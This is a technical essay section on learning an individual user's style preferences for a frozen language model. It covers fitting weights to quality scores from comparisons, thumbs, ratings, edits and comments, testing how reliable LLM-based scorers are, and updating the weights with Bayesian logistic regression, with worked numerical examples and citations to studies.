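The Drift paper shows separate results for only one PRISM user, for whom Drift reached about 70% accuracy from 50 examples. If the test used 30 pairs, for example, that accuracy would have a standard error of about eight points. Yu and colleagues measured a lower accuracy for Drift on PRISM with around 16 training comparisons per person, which is probably a better guide to what a typical new user would get. GPT-4 also did poorly when given PRISM users' self-descriptions and stated preferences, guessing their choices correctly about 57% of the time.

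Drift's simplicity may help when data are scarce, because 50 comparisons cannot determine 41 interdependent weights. Kim and colleagues report that logistic regression was less stable and less accurate on few examples. However, they labelled every preferred reply 1 and every rejected reply 0, as if quality were absolute. Their result therefore does not count against regression on score differences, which is the method that follows from the Bradley-Terry model.

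Cao and colleagues provide some evidence for regression. They kept each model's judgments on the 87 qualities fixed and fitted logistic weights to the preferences in each of 17 datasets. With 256 labels per dataset, the fitted weights predicted new preferences better than fine-tuning the model on the same number of labels did, for all four models tested. With 32 labels, two of the four models did better than without fitting and two did slightly worse. These labels mostly pool many people's tastes, so one person's choices might be easier or harder to fit.

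### Putting the scores on one scale

Standardising puts the qualities on a common scale. The designer scores a large reference set of replies, then divides each quality's scores by their standard deviation in that set. Subtracting the mean is also customary but unnecessary here, because the mean cancels in every comparison. A weight of 1 on length then has an effect comparable to a weight of 1 on warmth, so it makes sense to start every user's weights with the same uncertainty. The reference set must stay fixed, because a new standard deviation would change what all the stored weights mean. The designer should drop any quality that hardly varies, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation mostly magnifies error.

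When qualities are correlated, the designer also needs to multiply D by the inverse of Σ, the matrix of correlations between the standardised score differences, to separate them. In the example of brevity and directness, this turns (1, 0.8) into (1, 0), which is the user's real taste. The designer can estimate Σ from replies without any clicks from the user.

Correcting for the correlation between qualities makes each weight less certain. When two qualities have a correlation of 0.8, estimating either weight to a given precision takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons as it would if they were unrelated. For the overlapping chatbot qualities that Wojtowicz and colleagues measured, the factor is nearly two. Logistic regression makes the same correction automatically, with the same loss of precision. A partial correction is therefore safer than a full one when a user has made only a few choices.

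### Halo and length

Some correlation between scores comes from the rater, not the text. In a halo effect, a rater who likes a text scores it higher on every quality. If this effect adds half a point to all of a model's scores for reply A, a user who picks A seems to want more of every quality, and the choice reveals little about which one mattered.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in 12 models that marked student essays. Halo here means the correlation that remains between a rater's sub-scores after a statistical model has allowed for how good the essay is. On Brazilian exam essays it averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call cut the median from 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheaper models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses one call per criterion, citing research on halo in human raters that goes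 back to Thorndike in 1920. When models and two trained human raters marked the same essays on the same traits, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human, so models may be no worse than people in this respect. Scoring eight qualities separately takes eight times as many requests as a single call, but the extra requests are worthwhile if a single call would return scores that partly repeat one another.

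Length can also make largely unrelated qualities correlate, because a longer reply has more room for detail, examples and friendly remarks. Suppose a user wants short replies but is indifferent to detail, with true weights of −1 on length and 0 on detail, and the two qualities have a correlation of 0.7. If length is missing from the list, detail gets a weight of about −0.7, and the system starts writing vague replies even though the user has no objection to detail. Word count is exact and easy to compute, so there is little reason to leave it out.

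The designer can't assume whether longer or shorter replies will be preferred. In Cao and colleagues' data, the wordier reply was preferred 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that predictors using only surface features reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A scorer that agrees well with labels like these may have learned little beyond surface features.

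### What random error does to a weight

Suppose a scorer reports the true score plus random error. Its reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between texts:

ρ = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

When a noisy scorer rates one reply a point higher on insight than another, the best guess is that the real difference is only ρ points, where ρ is the scorer's reliability. This is because large observed differences are partly due to chance. A regression on the noisy scores therefore finds a weight of about ρ times the true one. If the true weight is 1.5 and the reliability is 0.6, the estimate approaches about 0.9. In logistic regression it is slightly lower, about 0.8, because the error also makes the user's choices look more random. More comparisons don't remove this bias, because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

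Learning from pairs makes the problem worse. If 60% of the variance in scores is real, but the true scores of two replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, their difference keeps only half of the real variation but all of the error. The reliability of the difference is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 0.43. Candidate replies that differ more from one another make both the scores and the choices more useful.

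A smaller weight is appropriate if the same noisy scorer will rate future replies, because the system should rely less on a noisy score. It can do harm when a correlated quality gains weight as a result. Suppose a user cares only about insight, so the true weights are 1 on insight and 0 on length. Insight is scored with a reliability of 0.6, length is measured exactly, and their true scores have a correlation of 0.5. Ordinary linear regression, used here because the arithmetic is simple, gives weights of 0.53 to insight and 0.24 to length. The system then pads this user's replies, and would still do so after a million comparisons.

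Averaging several ratings reduces random error but can't remove an error that a model makes every time. Three independent ratings with a reliability of 0.6 have a combined reliability of 0.82. But Sunkavalli found that repeating calls made a model's marks more consistent, but on most essay sets they were still less accurate than a second trained human's.

### How well models agree with people

The evidence on empathy is mixed. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), the best correlation between a model's scores and the average human rating was 0.70 for empathy, 0.80 for empowering the patient and 0.60 for being explicit. In *StoryMI* (2026), which rated generated therapy dialogues, the correlations for empathy, naturalness and coherence were all below 0.10 in absolute value, while depth and progress reached 0.33 and 0.36. One possible explanation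 is that the dialogues were all about equally empathetic, leaving few differences for two raters to agree on. If so, personalisation may have the same problem, because candidates from one frozen model also tend to be alike.

People often disagree about these qualities, which limits how well any model can match them. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared three models with three experts, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For overall empathy, the experts' median agreement with one another was 0.53, and the models' agreement with the experts ranged from 0.29 to 0.55, depending on the model and the prompt. For fluency, the experts' agreement was only 0.28.

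A scorer can have high overall accuracy and still be unreliable for some kinds of text. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a model matched the human verdict on formality for 89% of 100 texts, with 99% agreement on formal texts and 55% on informal ones. Most of the texts must have been formal, so a rater that always answered "formal" would also have had a high total. A user who wants informal replies would depend on the model's scores for informal texts, which are little better than chance.

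Agreement between models is easier to measure in bulk, though models can share the same mistake. Cao and colleagues found that, with a single reading, two models agreed on which reply had more of a quality 76.5% of the time, no better than their 77.1% agreement on which reply was better overall. Agreement on qualities rose to 90.7% when counting only cases in which each model picked the same reply after the two swapped places, but only about 30% of cases passed that filter. Among those cases, agreement was 96% for verbosity, 93% for warmth, 90% for formality and 76% for readability. A system that compares replies should therefore ask in both orders and treat a reversed answer as no difference.

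### Testing a scorer before relying on it

A designer can start without any human ratings by checking whether the scorer gives consistent scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, add typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to the rating instructions and see whether the scores change. They require a reliability above 0.7, the usual threshold in psychology. A designer can also reverse the wording of a question to detect a rater that agrees with everything. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did this by randomly giving raters either a statement or its reverse.

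A scorer that gives every text a 3 would pass most such checks, so a scorer must also respond when the quality changes. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed how much a sentence claimed, and people decided which way the verdict should move. At settings where the models' verdicts correctly stayed the same for about 95% of the wording-only edits, the models detected only 32% of the edits that changed the claim. Tone may be easier to judge than overclaiming, but the same test applies. A designer can add one friendly sentence to a reply and see whether the warmth score rises. If the clarity score also rises, the scorer has a halo problem, and if rearranging the paragraphs changes the warmth score, the scorer is responding to layout.

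The next step is to compare the scorer's judgements with people's on pairs of replies that the frozen model wrote to the same prompt, because those are the differences it will have to detect. With a hundred pairs, an agreement rate of 80% is accurate to within about eight percentage points. How often people agree with one another indicates the highest rate the scorer could reach, and the rate achieved by always picking the longer reply shows how much agreement is possible without understanding the quality. The definition of the quality also needs checking. *Play Favorites* (2025) measured conciseness by asking how focused the output was on the input, so a long reply that never strayed from the question would count as concise, even though a user who wants a two-line answer means something else by the word.

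These tests need repeating when the scoring model changes. In Sunkavalli's study, all five changes of model version shifted the marks, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A uniform shift cancels out when the same version scores both replies, but a change in the spread of the marks would silently rescale every user's stored weights. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the five shifts. A fixed set of replies would serve the same purpose for a personalised system, with the spread of each quality's scores checked as well as the average.

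## Turning sparse and mixed feedback into evidence

Quality scores describe the replies, but only a user's reactions can show which qualities that user wants. The examples so far have used comparisons between replies, but most chat products show only one reply at a time. The user may click thumbs up or down, give a rating, edit the text, complain, ask for another version or copy a paragraph. Most often they just type the next message. To learn from all these reactions, a system needs a model of how probable each one is for a user with given weights.

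### How often users react

Users rarely click feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), or roughly one click for every two people. Their messages contained more evidence. A language model detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, or around eight per developer, and the sentiment was negative about seven times as often as positive.

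The pattern is similar in a consumer product. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, using logs that users had agreed to share.

| What the user did | Times per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| Repeated the question | 258 |
| Rephrased the question | 119 |
| Wrote again too soon to have read the reply | 19 |
| Complained | 5 |
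| Dismissed the reply | 5 |
| Clicked "dislike" | 1.6 |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. They counted any request for something the first reply had left out, whereas Nam and colleagues counted only messages with an emotional tone.

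Replacing thumbs with another rating control doesn't seem to help much. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives, and one said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". Some participants with a serious problem looked for another way to report it because they thought the thumbs were for voting. A click on a thumb could open a short list of reasons, which would make the click much easier to interpret.

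### One formula for many signals

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a paper on teaching robots, Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed treating every kind of feedback as a choice. The person has several options, each option c stands for some behaviour with reward r(c), and the person picks it with probability

P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With two replies and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. It covers other signals once the designer has decided what the user was comparing the reply with.

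| Signal | What the user compares | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reply A with reply B | σ(w·[φ(A) − φ(B)]) |
| Thumbs-up | The reply with a personal standard, b | σ(w·φ − b) |
| Rating of k or more | The reply with a personal standard for k marks, bₖ | σ(w·φ − bₖ) |
| Edit | The edited text y′ with the original y | σ(w·[φ(y′) − φ(y)]) |
| Request to regenerate | The reply with the one they expect next, worth m, less the trouble of waiting, t | σ(m − t − w·φ) |
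| Comment asking for more of quality i | The reply with one that has a point more of it | σ(wᵢ) |

Copying fits the same form as a thumbs-up, with its own threshold for when a reply is worth copying.

For thumbs feedback, the user with weights of 1.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth might have a standard of b = 1.0. If they click at all, they give the brief reply A, worth 1.5, a thumbs-up with probability σ(0.5), or 0.62, and the warm reply B, worth 0.5, a thumbs-up with probability 0.38. A more lenient user with the same weights but a standard of −1.0 would approve of A 92% of the time and B 82%. A user's share of thumbs-up therefore depends mostly on their standard, and the system has to learn b along with the weights. If a user approves of everything, they most likely have a very low standard, and the system can learn almost nothing about their taste from their clicks.

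Anything that affects two replies equally cancels when the user compares them, but not when the user gives a single reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because that rating depends on the user's stored standard, b. If a question has no good answer, every reply to it may get a thumbs-down, whatever its style. And if a new version of the scoring model gives every text half a point more for warmth, each user's stored b will be wrong.

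Ratings raise the same problem at every mark, because they depend on a user's standards as well as their taste. Suppose our user's standards for two, three, four and five marks are −1, 0, 1 and 2. Reply A then gets five marks with probability 0.38 and four with probability 0.24. Someone with the same taste whose standards are all two points lower gives A five marks 82% of the time. Averaging the marks would make this second person seem to like brevity more. Learning four standards per user takes many ratings, so a sensible shortcut is to use the same gaps between standards for everyone and learn one shift per user.

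### What an edit shows

Suppose the system answers the kettle question with reply B, which is warm but not brief and scores (0, 1). The user deletes a paragraph on the chemistry of limescale and keeps the friendly opening. The edited text scores (1, 1), so the difference is (1, 0), and the model gives this edit a probability of σ(1.5), or 0.82.

The result depends only on the weight for brevity, whereas a choice between A and B gives information only about the difference between the two weights. An edit often changes one quality and leaves the rest alone, which makes it cleaner evidence than a choice between two replies that differ in many ways. If the user had also cut the friendly opening, the edited text would have scored (1, 0), and the edit would have given the same information as choosing A over B.

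Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, worked out when it is legitimate to read an edit as a comparison. Let c(y) be the amount of editing that reply y needs on average. Let π be the original model's probability for a reply, and let the ideal model π* give each reply a probability proportional to π(y)·e^(−c(y)/τ), where τ is a constant. Their main assumption concerns q(y′ | y), the probability that the user turns y into y′:

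q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = π*(y′) / π*(y).

In words, users change a text into a better one more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much the ideal model favours the better one. A pair of texts can enter the logs in two ways. Either the model writes y and the user turns it into y′, or the model writes y′ and the user turns it into y. The first has probability π(y)·q(y′ | y) and the second π(y′)·q(y | y′). Dividing the first by the sum of both makes the original model's probabilities cancel, which leaves

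σ([c(y) − c(y′)] / τ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the editing saved as the reward.

A system could also treat the edited text as a perfect answer to imitate. Misra and colleagues compared the two readings, using a language model to simulate users with hidden preferences such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful". They trained on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails, then measured how much editing 200 further replies needed, as a proportion of each reply's length.

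| Trained on summaries from users who … | No training | Imitating edits | Edits as comparisons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed everything they disliked | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| fixed only some of it each time | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

Imitating edited text works only if users finish editing. When they stop halfway, the text is better than the original but still not what they want. Treating the edit as a comparison assumes only that it improved the text. On emails, this approach led to the least editing of any method with both kinds of user (0.34). The poor result of 1.08 may be partly due to retraining, since models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. A short list of user weights around a frozen model can't cause this repetition, so comparisons look like the better way to interpret edits here.

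A user who leaves a reply unedited may like it, or may not think it worth the effort to change. If our user counts the effort of an edit as 1.0, they will shorten reply B with probability σ(1.5 − 1.0), or 0.62. The other 38% of the time, they will leave the reply unedited even though they would prefer it without the paragraph on limescale.

### Reading a comment

Comments are rare, but they can name a quality outright. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built an early system that learned from free-form messages. In their game, a learner steered a robot around coloured shapes whose values only a teacher could see, and the teacher sent messages after each round. They modelled the sentiment of a message, s, as

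s = f·w + random error,

where w holds the value of each kind of object and f shows what the message is about. "Good job" is about the objects the learner has just collected. "Top left would have been better" is about the objects in that corner. "I think yellow is bad" is about one feature and nothing else. The equivalents for text would be "great answer", which concerns all the reply's scores together, "two lines would have done", which concerns an imagined reply, and "too chatty", which points to warmth directly.

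In games played by 104 human teacher-learner pairs, 63% of rounds included praise or criticism of the learner's play, 34% included a description of good or bad features, and 6% included an alternative. Teachers described features early on and switched to praise as the learner improved, so the most specific comments may come in a user's first few sessions. Another 148 people then taught computer learners live. A neural network trained on the earlier games and a learner that took messages literally both averaged 35% of the highest possible score. A learner that also drew conclusions from what teachers left out averaged 43%, close to the 44% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

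One of those conclusions was that features the teacher didn't mention were probably not worth having. That is reasonable in a game with nine features and a teacher who is trying to teach, but it would be risky in a writing assistant, where a user who asks for a shorter reply hasn't said anything against warmth.

The words people use for the option they want are also informative. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,568 messages from pairs of people playing a game in which one booked flights for the other. If someone asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the most expensive, they probably care about the airline, because they could have described the flight by its price. A model that used this reasoning predicted the best flight in new situations more accurately than one that used only the choice of flight, a relative improvement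 of 12%. If our user picks A over B and calls it "the short one", the comment shows which of the two weights was responsible.

A language model has to interpret these comments, and it does so not very reliably. In the study by Nam and colleagues, the model's sentiment labels matched the human labels for 75% of 150 messages. Developers often paste in error messages, which the model at first misclassified as complaints. Liu, Zhang and Choi used a small model to sort messages into positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback, and it was right 55% of the time. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but the probability model can allow for them. If the system reads a comment correctly with probability 0.75 and otherwise learns nothing, the probability of a request for brevity becomes 0.75·σ(w₁) + 0.25·½. This can't fall below 0.125 whatever the value of w₁, so one misread comment can't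 outweigh a long record of clear signals.

The content of a complaint can matter even when using it makes a reply look worse to others. Liu, Zhang and Choi had a strong model rewrite replies that users had complained about, either from scratch or using the complaint. A general reward model that wasn't given the complaint preferred the rewrite that used it only 19% of the time, compared with 48% when the model was given the complaint. Training a model on the rewrites that used complaints improved its answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones, so even accurate feedback about one conversation may not generalise.

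### Adding the signals up

If the signals are independent once the weights are known, the probability of the whole record is the product of their probabilities. It is easier to add the logarithms:

L(w, b) = Σ log P(signal | w, b, β),

where b stands for all the user's standards and each type of signal has its own reliability, β, which multiplies everything inside σ. A β near zero makes that type of signal nearly irrelevant.

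Suppose the system has two candidate descriptions of a new user. The first, which is correct, has weights of 1.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, and the second swaps these weights. The system has received the edit that shortened reply B and a thumbs-up for reply A, and it assumes the user's standard is 1.0.

| | Brevity 1.5, warmth 0.5 | Brevity 0.5, warmth 1.5 | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
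| Edit | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Thumbs-up for A | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The total gain is 0.77, and e^0.77 is about 2.2, so the odds on the true description rise from even to 2.2 to 1. If thumbs have a reliability of 0.5, the thumb contributes 0.25 and the odds end at 1.7 to 1. The thumb is also weaker evidence if the system doesn't know the user's standard. If standards of 1.0 and −1.0 are equally plausible, the thumb on its own moves the odds from even to 1.3 to 1 instead of 1.6 to 1.

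With several types of signal, a designer can fix the reliability β of comparisons at 1 and measure the reliability of the other types relative to it. One user won't supply enough data for this, so the estimates have to come from many users who give more than one type of signal.

The same approach can measure how much evidence very weak signals provide. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and gaze while paid volunteers read pairs of replies. With these data, a model correctly predicted which reply they preferred 64% of the time, compared with 55% from the text alone. To tell the two descriptions of our user apart, a system would need about 14 such predictions for A and B to gain as much evidence as it expects from one real choice. Recording mouse movements requires no extra effort from the user, so collecting that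 many predictions may be worthwhile, but webcam tracking is intrusive for a benefit as small as shorter emails.

Adding the logarithms overcounts evidence when several signals have the same cause. Someone who dislikes a long reply may click thumbs-down, write "too long" and then trim the text. These reactions express one opinion, and a system that treats them as three independent ones will become too confident. A simple safeguard is to use only the most specific signal about each reply, here the edit.

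### Signals with another cause

Users often give a thumbs up or thumbs down for reasons unrelated to style. Hong and colleagues had a language model label the reasons behind 1,000 cases of negative feedback, and people checked the categories. Verbosity accounted for 34% of cases, unfinished tasks for 25%, factual errors for 11% and an unsuitable emotional tone for only 2%. The most common reason for positive feedback was accuracy.

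Suppose reply A gives our user the wrong descaling instructions and gets a thumbs-down. A system that considers only brevity and warmth calculates that this is 1.6 times as likely from a user who prefers warmth as from one who prefers brevity, so it wrongly shifts its estimate towards warmth. Including a correctness score in the reward, with the same weight for every user, addresses this. If a wrong answer lowers the reward by 3 points, the probability of a thumbs-down is 0.92 for the user who prefers brevity and 0.97 for the user who prefers warmth, so the click hardly changes the estimate of our user's taste.

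Praise can also mislead in ways other than rewarding flattery. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that many of the prompts behind positive feedback in one dataset were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, with users praising the model to encourage it. Negative feedback can mislead when a user objects to a model rightly refusing a request. *WildReward* (2026), which collected about 186,000 examples of feedback from chat logs, used a language model to find such objections and corrected about 572 of them.

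*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on recommender systems showing that only a small percentage of users rate things, which skews the data towards more expressive people. The skew does less harm when a system learns each user's weights from that user's own reactions. It still matters for the standards and reliabilities, because a system would estimate them from people who click a lot and apply them to people who rarely do.

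Silence is very weak evidence of approval. Suppose a user clicks thumbs-down on 2% of the replies they dislike and never clicks otherwise. Silence has a probability of 1 after a reply they like and 0.98 after one they dislike, so it raises the odds that they liked the reply by a factor of only 1.02. Some dissatisfied users leave. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of conversations ended straight after a poor response to the complaint. Inactivity can also be a good sign. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), experienced users of a paper-finding tool clicked through to papers 24% less often than they had at first, apparently because the list of results already gave them enough information.

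Users may also click a button for reasons its label doesn't suggest. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a tool that comments on research papers and lets users mark each comment as resolved. Users did this for 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down, so many of them were probably using the button to dismiss comments rather than as a sign that they were useful.

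Comparisons can be biased too. Qu and colleagues tested T-POP with some choices flipped at random, but real errors tend to lean in one direction. Suppose reply A is worth 1 more in reward than reply B to our user, who also slightly favours whichever reply is on the left, as if it were worth an extra 0.5. They then choose A 82% of the time when it is on the left and 62% of the time when it is on the right. If the system always puts the reply it predicts is better, here A, on the left, it will estimate the difference in reward as 1.5 instead of 1. Shuffling the positions and adding a term for position to the formula corrects this.

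Length is harder to deal with because, even though it has its own weight, choices alone can't show whether someone wants a longer reply or is merely impressed by it. Chang and colleagues also found that readers pay most attention to the early part of a reply, so a friendly closing line may raise a reply's warmth score even if the user never reads that line.

### Learning what a reaction means

Some reactions mean different things from different users. *WildReward* counts a relevant follow-up question as positive feedback because it shows interest. Liu, Zhang and Choi count a request for missing information as negative. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns and those with positive sentiment about six, so a long exchange may be a sign of trouble. A curious user and a frustrated one can both ask another question, and no fixed rule will classify both correctly.

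In interaction-grounded learning, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2021, the system has to work out which reactions mean satisfaction. Suppose it can answer in five styles, and a user is satisfied 90% of the time with the first and 10% of the time with each of the others. The system tries the styles at random and sees one of two reactions, such as a short "ok" or a follow-up question. The first style accounts for 69% (0.9/1.3) of the replies that satisfy the user. It accounts for only 3% of the replies that don't, and each of the other styles accounts for about 24%. The reaction that mostly follows a single style must therefore mean satisfaction. This works whether the user says "ok" when pleased or when giving up.

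The first versions of interaction-grounded learning assumed that a reaction means the same thing for everyone. Maghakian and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2023. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to conversations of several turns in which the user reacts only at the end. The extended method's regret over T conversations provably grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average loss per conversation shrinks towards zero. In a simulation with the same five probabilities at the final step, the meaning of the feedback was reversed in 30% of rounds, depending on a context the system could see. After 40,000 rounds the average reward was close to 0.70, against a best possible 0.729. On about 3,700 restaurant and cinema bookings, with wrong replies written by a language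 model, the average reward reached 0.95 out of 1.

The method needs far more data than one person will supply, and it depends on two assumptions that may not hold for a writing assistant. The first is that the reply affects the user's reaction only through their satisfaction. A long reply breaks this assumption because it delays the next message whether the user likes it or not. The second is that satisfaction is less common than dissatisfaction. If a user likes four of the five styles and dislikes one, the dissatisfied reaction points to a single style, and the system will mistake dissatisfaction for satisfaction and vice versa.

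An occasional comparison resolves this ambiguity with little effort. If a user tends to ask follow-up questions after the kind of reply they choose in comparisons, a follow-up question is a good sign from that user. The system can start by assuming that a reaction means what it does for most people, and revise that assumption only when the user's own choices contradict it.

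## Updating one user's weights after each signal

The formulas so far give the probability of each signal, given the user's weights. A learner uses them in reverse to infer which weights are probable, given the signals. It should produce an uncertainty as well as an estimate, because an estimated weight of 1.5 is much less certain after two comparisons than after two hundred.

### Bayesian logistic regression

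The basic method is Bayesian logistic regression. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the user weights before any feedback, and multiplies it by the probability of each signal to get the posterior. The usual prior is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with mean m₀ and precision matrix Λ₀. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a high precision means little uncertainty. For each comparison i, let zᵢ be the quality scores of the chosen reply minus those of the rejected one. The posterior is then proportional to

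exp(−½(w − m₀)ᵀΛ₀(w − m₀)) · σ(w·z₁) · σ(w·z₂) · … · σ(w·zₙ).

This function has a single peak, which a computer can find in a few steps. The peak, m, is the most probable set of weights and satisfies

Λ₀(m − m₀) = Σ (1 − pᵢ)zᵢ,

where pᵢ = σ(m·zᵢ) is the probability that the fitted weights give to the choice the user actually made. Each choice pulls the weights towards the qualities of the chosen reply, and a surprising choice pulls harder. The prior pulls them back towards m₀.

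The exact posterior isn't Gaussian, but the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Its precision is

Λ = Λ₀ + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both options were equally likely under the weights and 0.05 when the weights predicted the choice with 95% confidence, so predictable choices add little information.

In this example, each weight has a standard normal prior, and the user repeatedly chooses the shorter of two replies that differ only by one unit of brevity.

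| Choices of the shorter reply | Brevity weight | Variance | Predicted chance of the next such choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

The warmth weight is still 0, with a variance of 1, because the replies never differed in warmth. The last column uses only the most probable weight. Averaging over the whole posterior lowers the final prediction from 0.84 to about 0.82.

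If the user picks the shorter reply an eleventh time, the weight rises only to 1.70. If they pick the longer one, it falls to 1.32.

The off-diagonal entries of the matrix matter when replies differ in several ways. Suppose our user first chooses the brief reply A over the warm reply B. This moves the brevity weight to 0.34 and the warmth weight to −0.34, although the user's true warmth weight is +0.5. The choice depends only on the difference between the two weights, so the matrix now contains a positive correlation between them. If one is higher than estimated, the other probably is too. When the user next prefers A to reply C, which is neither brief nor warm, the brevity weight rises to 0.63. The warmth weight also rises slightly, to −0.29, even though A and C are equally warm. A learner that stored only a separate variance for each weight would not make this correction.

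Other signals need only small changes to the update. For a thumbs-up, the learner can treat the user's standard, b, as one more weight with a score of −1. A signal's reliability, β, multiplies z, so a thumbs-up with a reliability of 0.5 adds about a quarter as much precision as a comparison with the same z.

### Why the learner needs a prior

Without a prior, the method fails on the first choice. If the user picks the shorter reply, the probability of that choice, σ(w), keeps rising as w grows, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. It is still infinite after ten consistent choices. The problem is more common with longer lists of qualities. With eight qualities, some set of weights will almost always fit the first eight comparisons perfectly, even if the user clicked at random. With sixteen comparisons, there is still an even chance that some set of weights will fit random clicks perfectly.

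Shenfeld and colleagues prevent this by penalising the squared weights, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. They refit each new user's weights on all past choices, and the curvature of the penalised fit is the Laplace precision given above.

A wider prior makes early learning faster. After one choice of the shorter reply, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a brevity weight of 0.12, compared with 0.40 for a standard deviation of 1 and 1.04 for a standard deviation of 2. Under the standard normal prior, about 95% of users have weights between −2 and 2, and would choose the shorter reply between 12% and 88% of the time. A designer who has data from earlier users can estimate the prior's centre and width instead of assuming them.

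The designer also has to fix how consistently people choose, because only the product of weight and consistency can be estimated from the data. If the designer keeps the same prior on the weights but assumes choices are four times as consistent, the first choice raises the predicted chance of the next one to 0.88 instead of 0.60. A designer who changes the assumed consistency should rescale the prior to match.

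*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests this basic learner in short sessions. A language model played students who each asked 24 questions and, for each question, chose between answers written in two of six teaching personas, such as a rigorous prover or a patient step-by-step coach. The learner had seven weights per student, a Gaussian prior and a Laplace update after every choice. It removed 27% to 30% of the avoidable regret that showing random pairs would have caused. The best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight, would have removed 81% to 85%. That target is demanding because seven weights chosen in hindsight can fit 24 questions closely, and no time is spent learning them. The full system, whose most important addition is a prior learned from earlier students, removed 44% to 48%.

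### Simpler and more flexible learners

The simplest alternative takes a single gradient step after each comparison:

w ← w + η(1 − p)z,

where η is a fixed step size. Drift's one-step formula has the same direction as one such step from zero, taken over all past comparisons at once. The method stores only the weights, so it can't tell a well-established weight from a guess. Suppose our user's brevity weight has reached 1.5 and η is 0.5. One careless choice of the longer reply then lowers the weight by 0.41, whether it comes after ten comparisons or ten thousand. In the Bayesian learner, the same slip after 100 comparisons lowers the weight by about 0.05.

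A one-pass Bayesian update uses the posterior after each signal as the prior for the next, so it keeps the matrix but not the past signals. This loses a little accuracy, because the learner never recalculates the old curvature terms at the new weights. After ten choices of the shorter reply, updating one choice at a time gives a brevity weight of 1.57 with a variance of 0.35, while refitting on all ten gives 1.63 and 0.42. The lower variance means the one-pass version is slightly overconfident.

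| Learner | Stored for one user with eight qualities | Work per signal | Effect of a careless choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | 8 numbers | Almost none | Never gets smaller |
| One-pass Bayesian update | 44 numbers | One small matrix update | Shrinks as evidence builds up |
| Refit on the full history | 8 numbers per comparison | Grows with the history | Shrinks as evidence builds up |
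| Small neural network | Up to about 100,000 parameters, plus recent data | Occasional retraining | The network may memorise it |

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, measured how much time one-pass updates save on a much larger problem, a general reward model with 4,096 features. Over T comparisons, the total time grows as T² log T for repeated refitting and in proportion to T for one-pass updating. When each method picked its own 6,400 comparisons, one-pass updating reached 70.4% accuracy in 1,489 seconds and refitting reached 69.8% in 4,982 seconds. With randomly picked comparisons, refitting was slightly more accurate (69.5% against 69.0%).

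With eight qualities, one-pass updates save little storage or computation. A thousand comparisons take up about 32 KB, and an ordinary processor can refit the weights to them almost instantly. If the system also keeps the replies themselves, the designer can rescore them after changing the scoring model or adding a quality. Refitting therefore seems the better default for a short list of qualities. The main reason to prefer one-pass updates is privacy, since the system can delete each comparison after using it.

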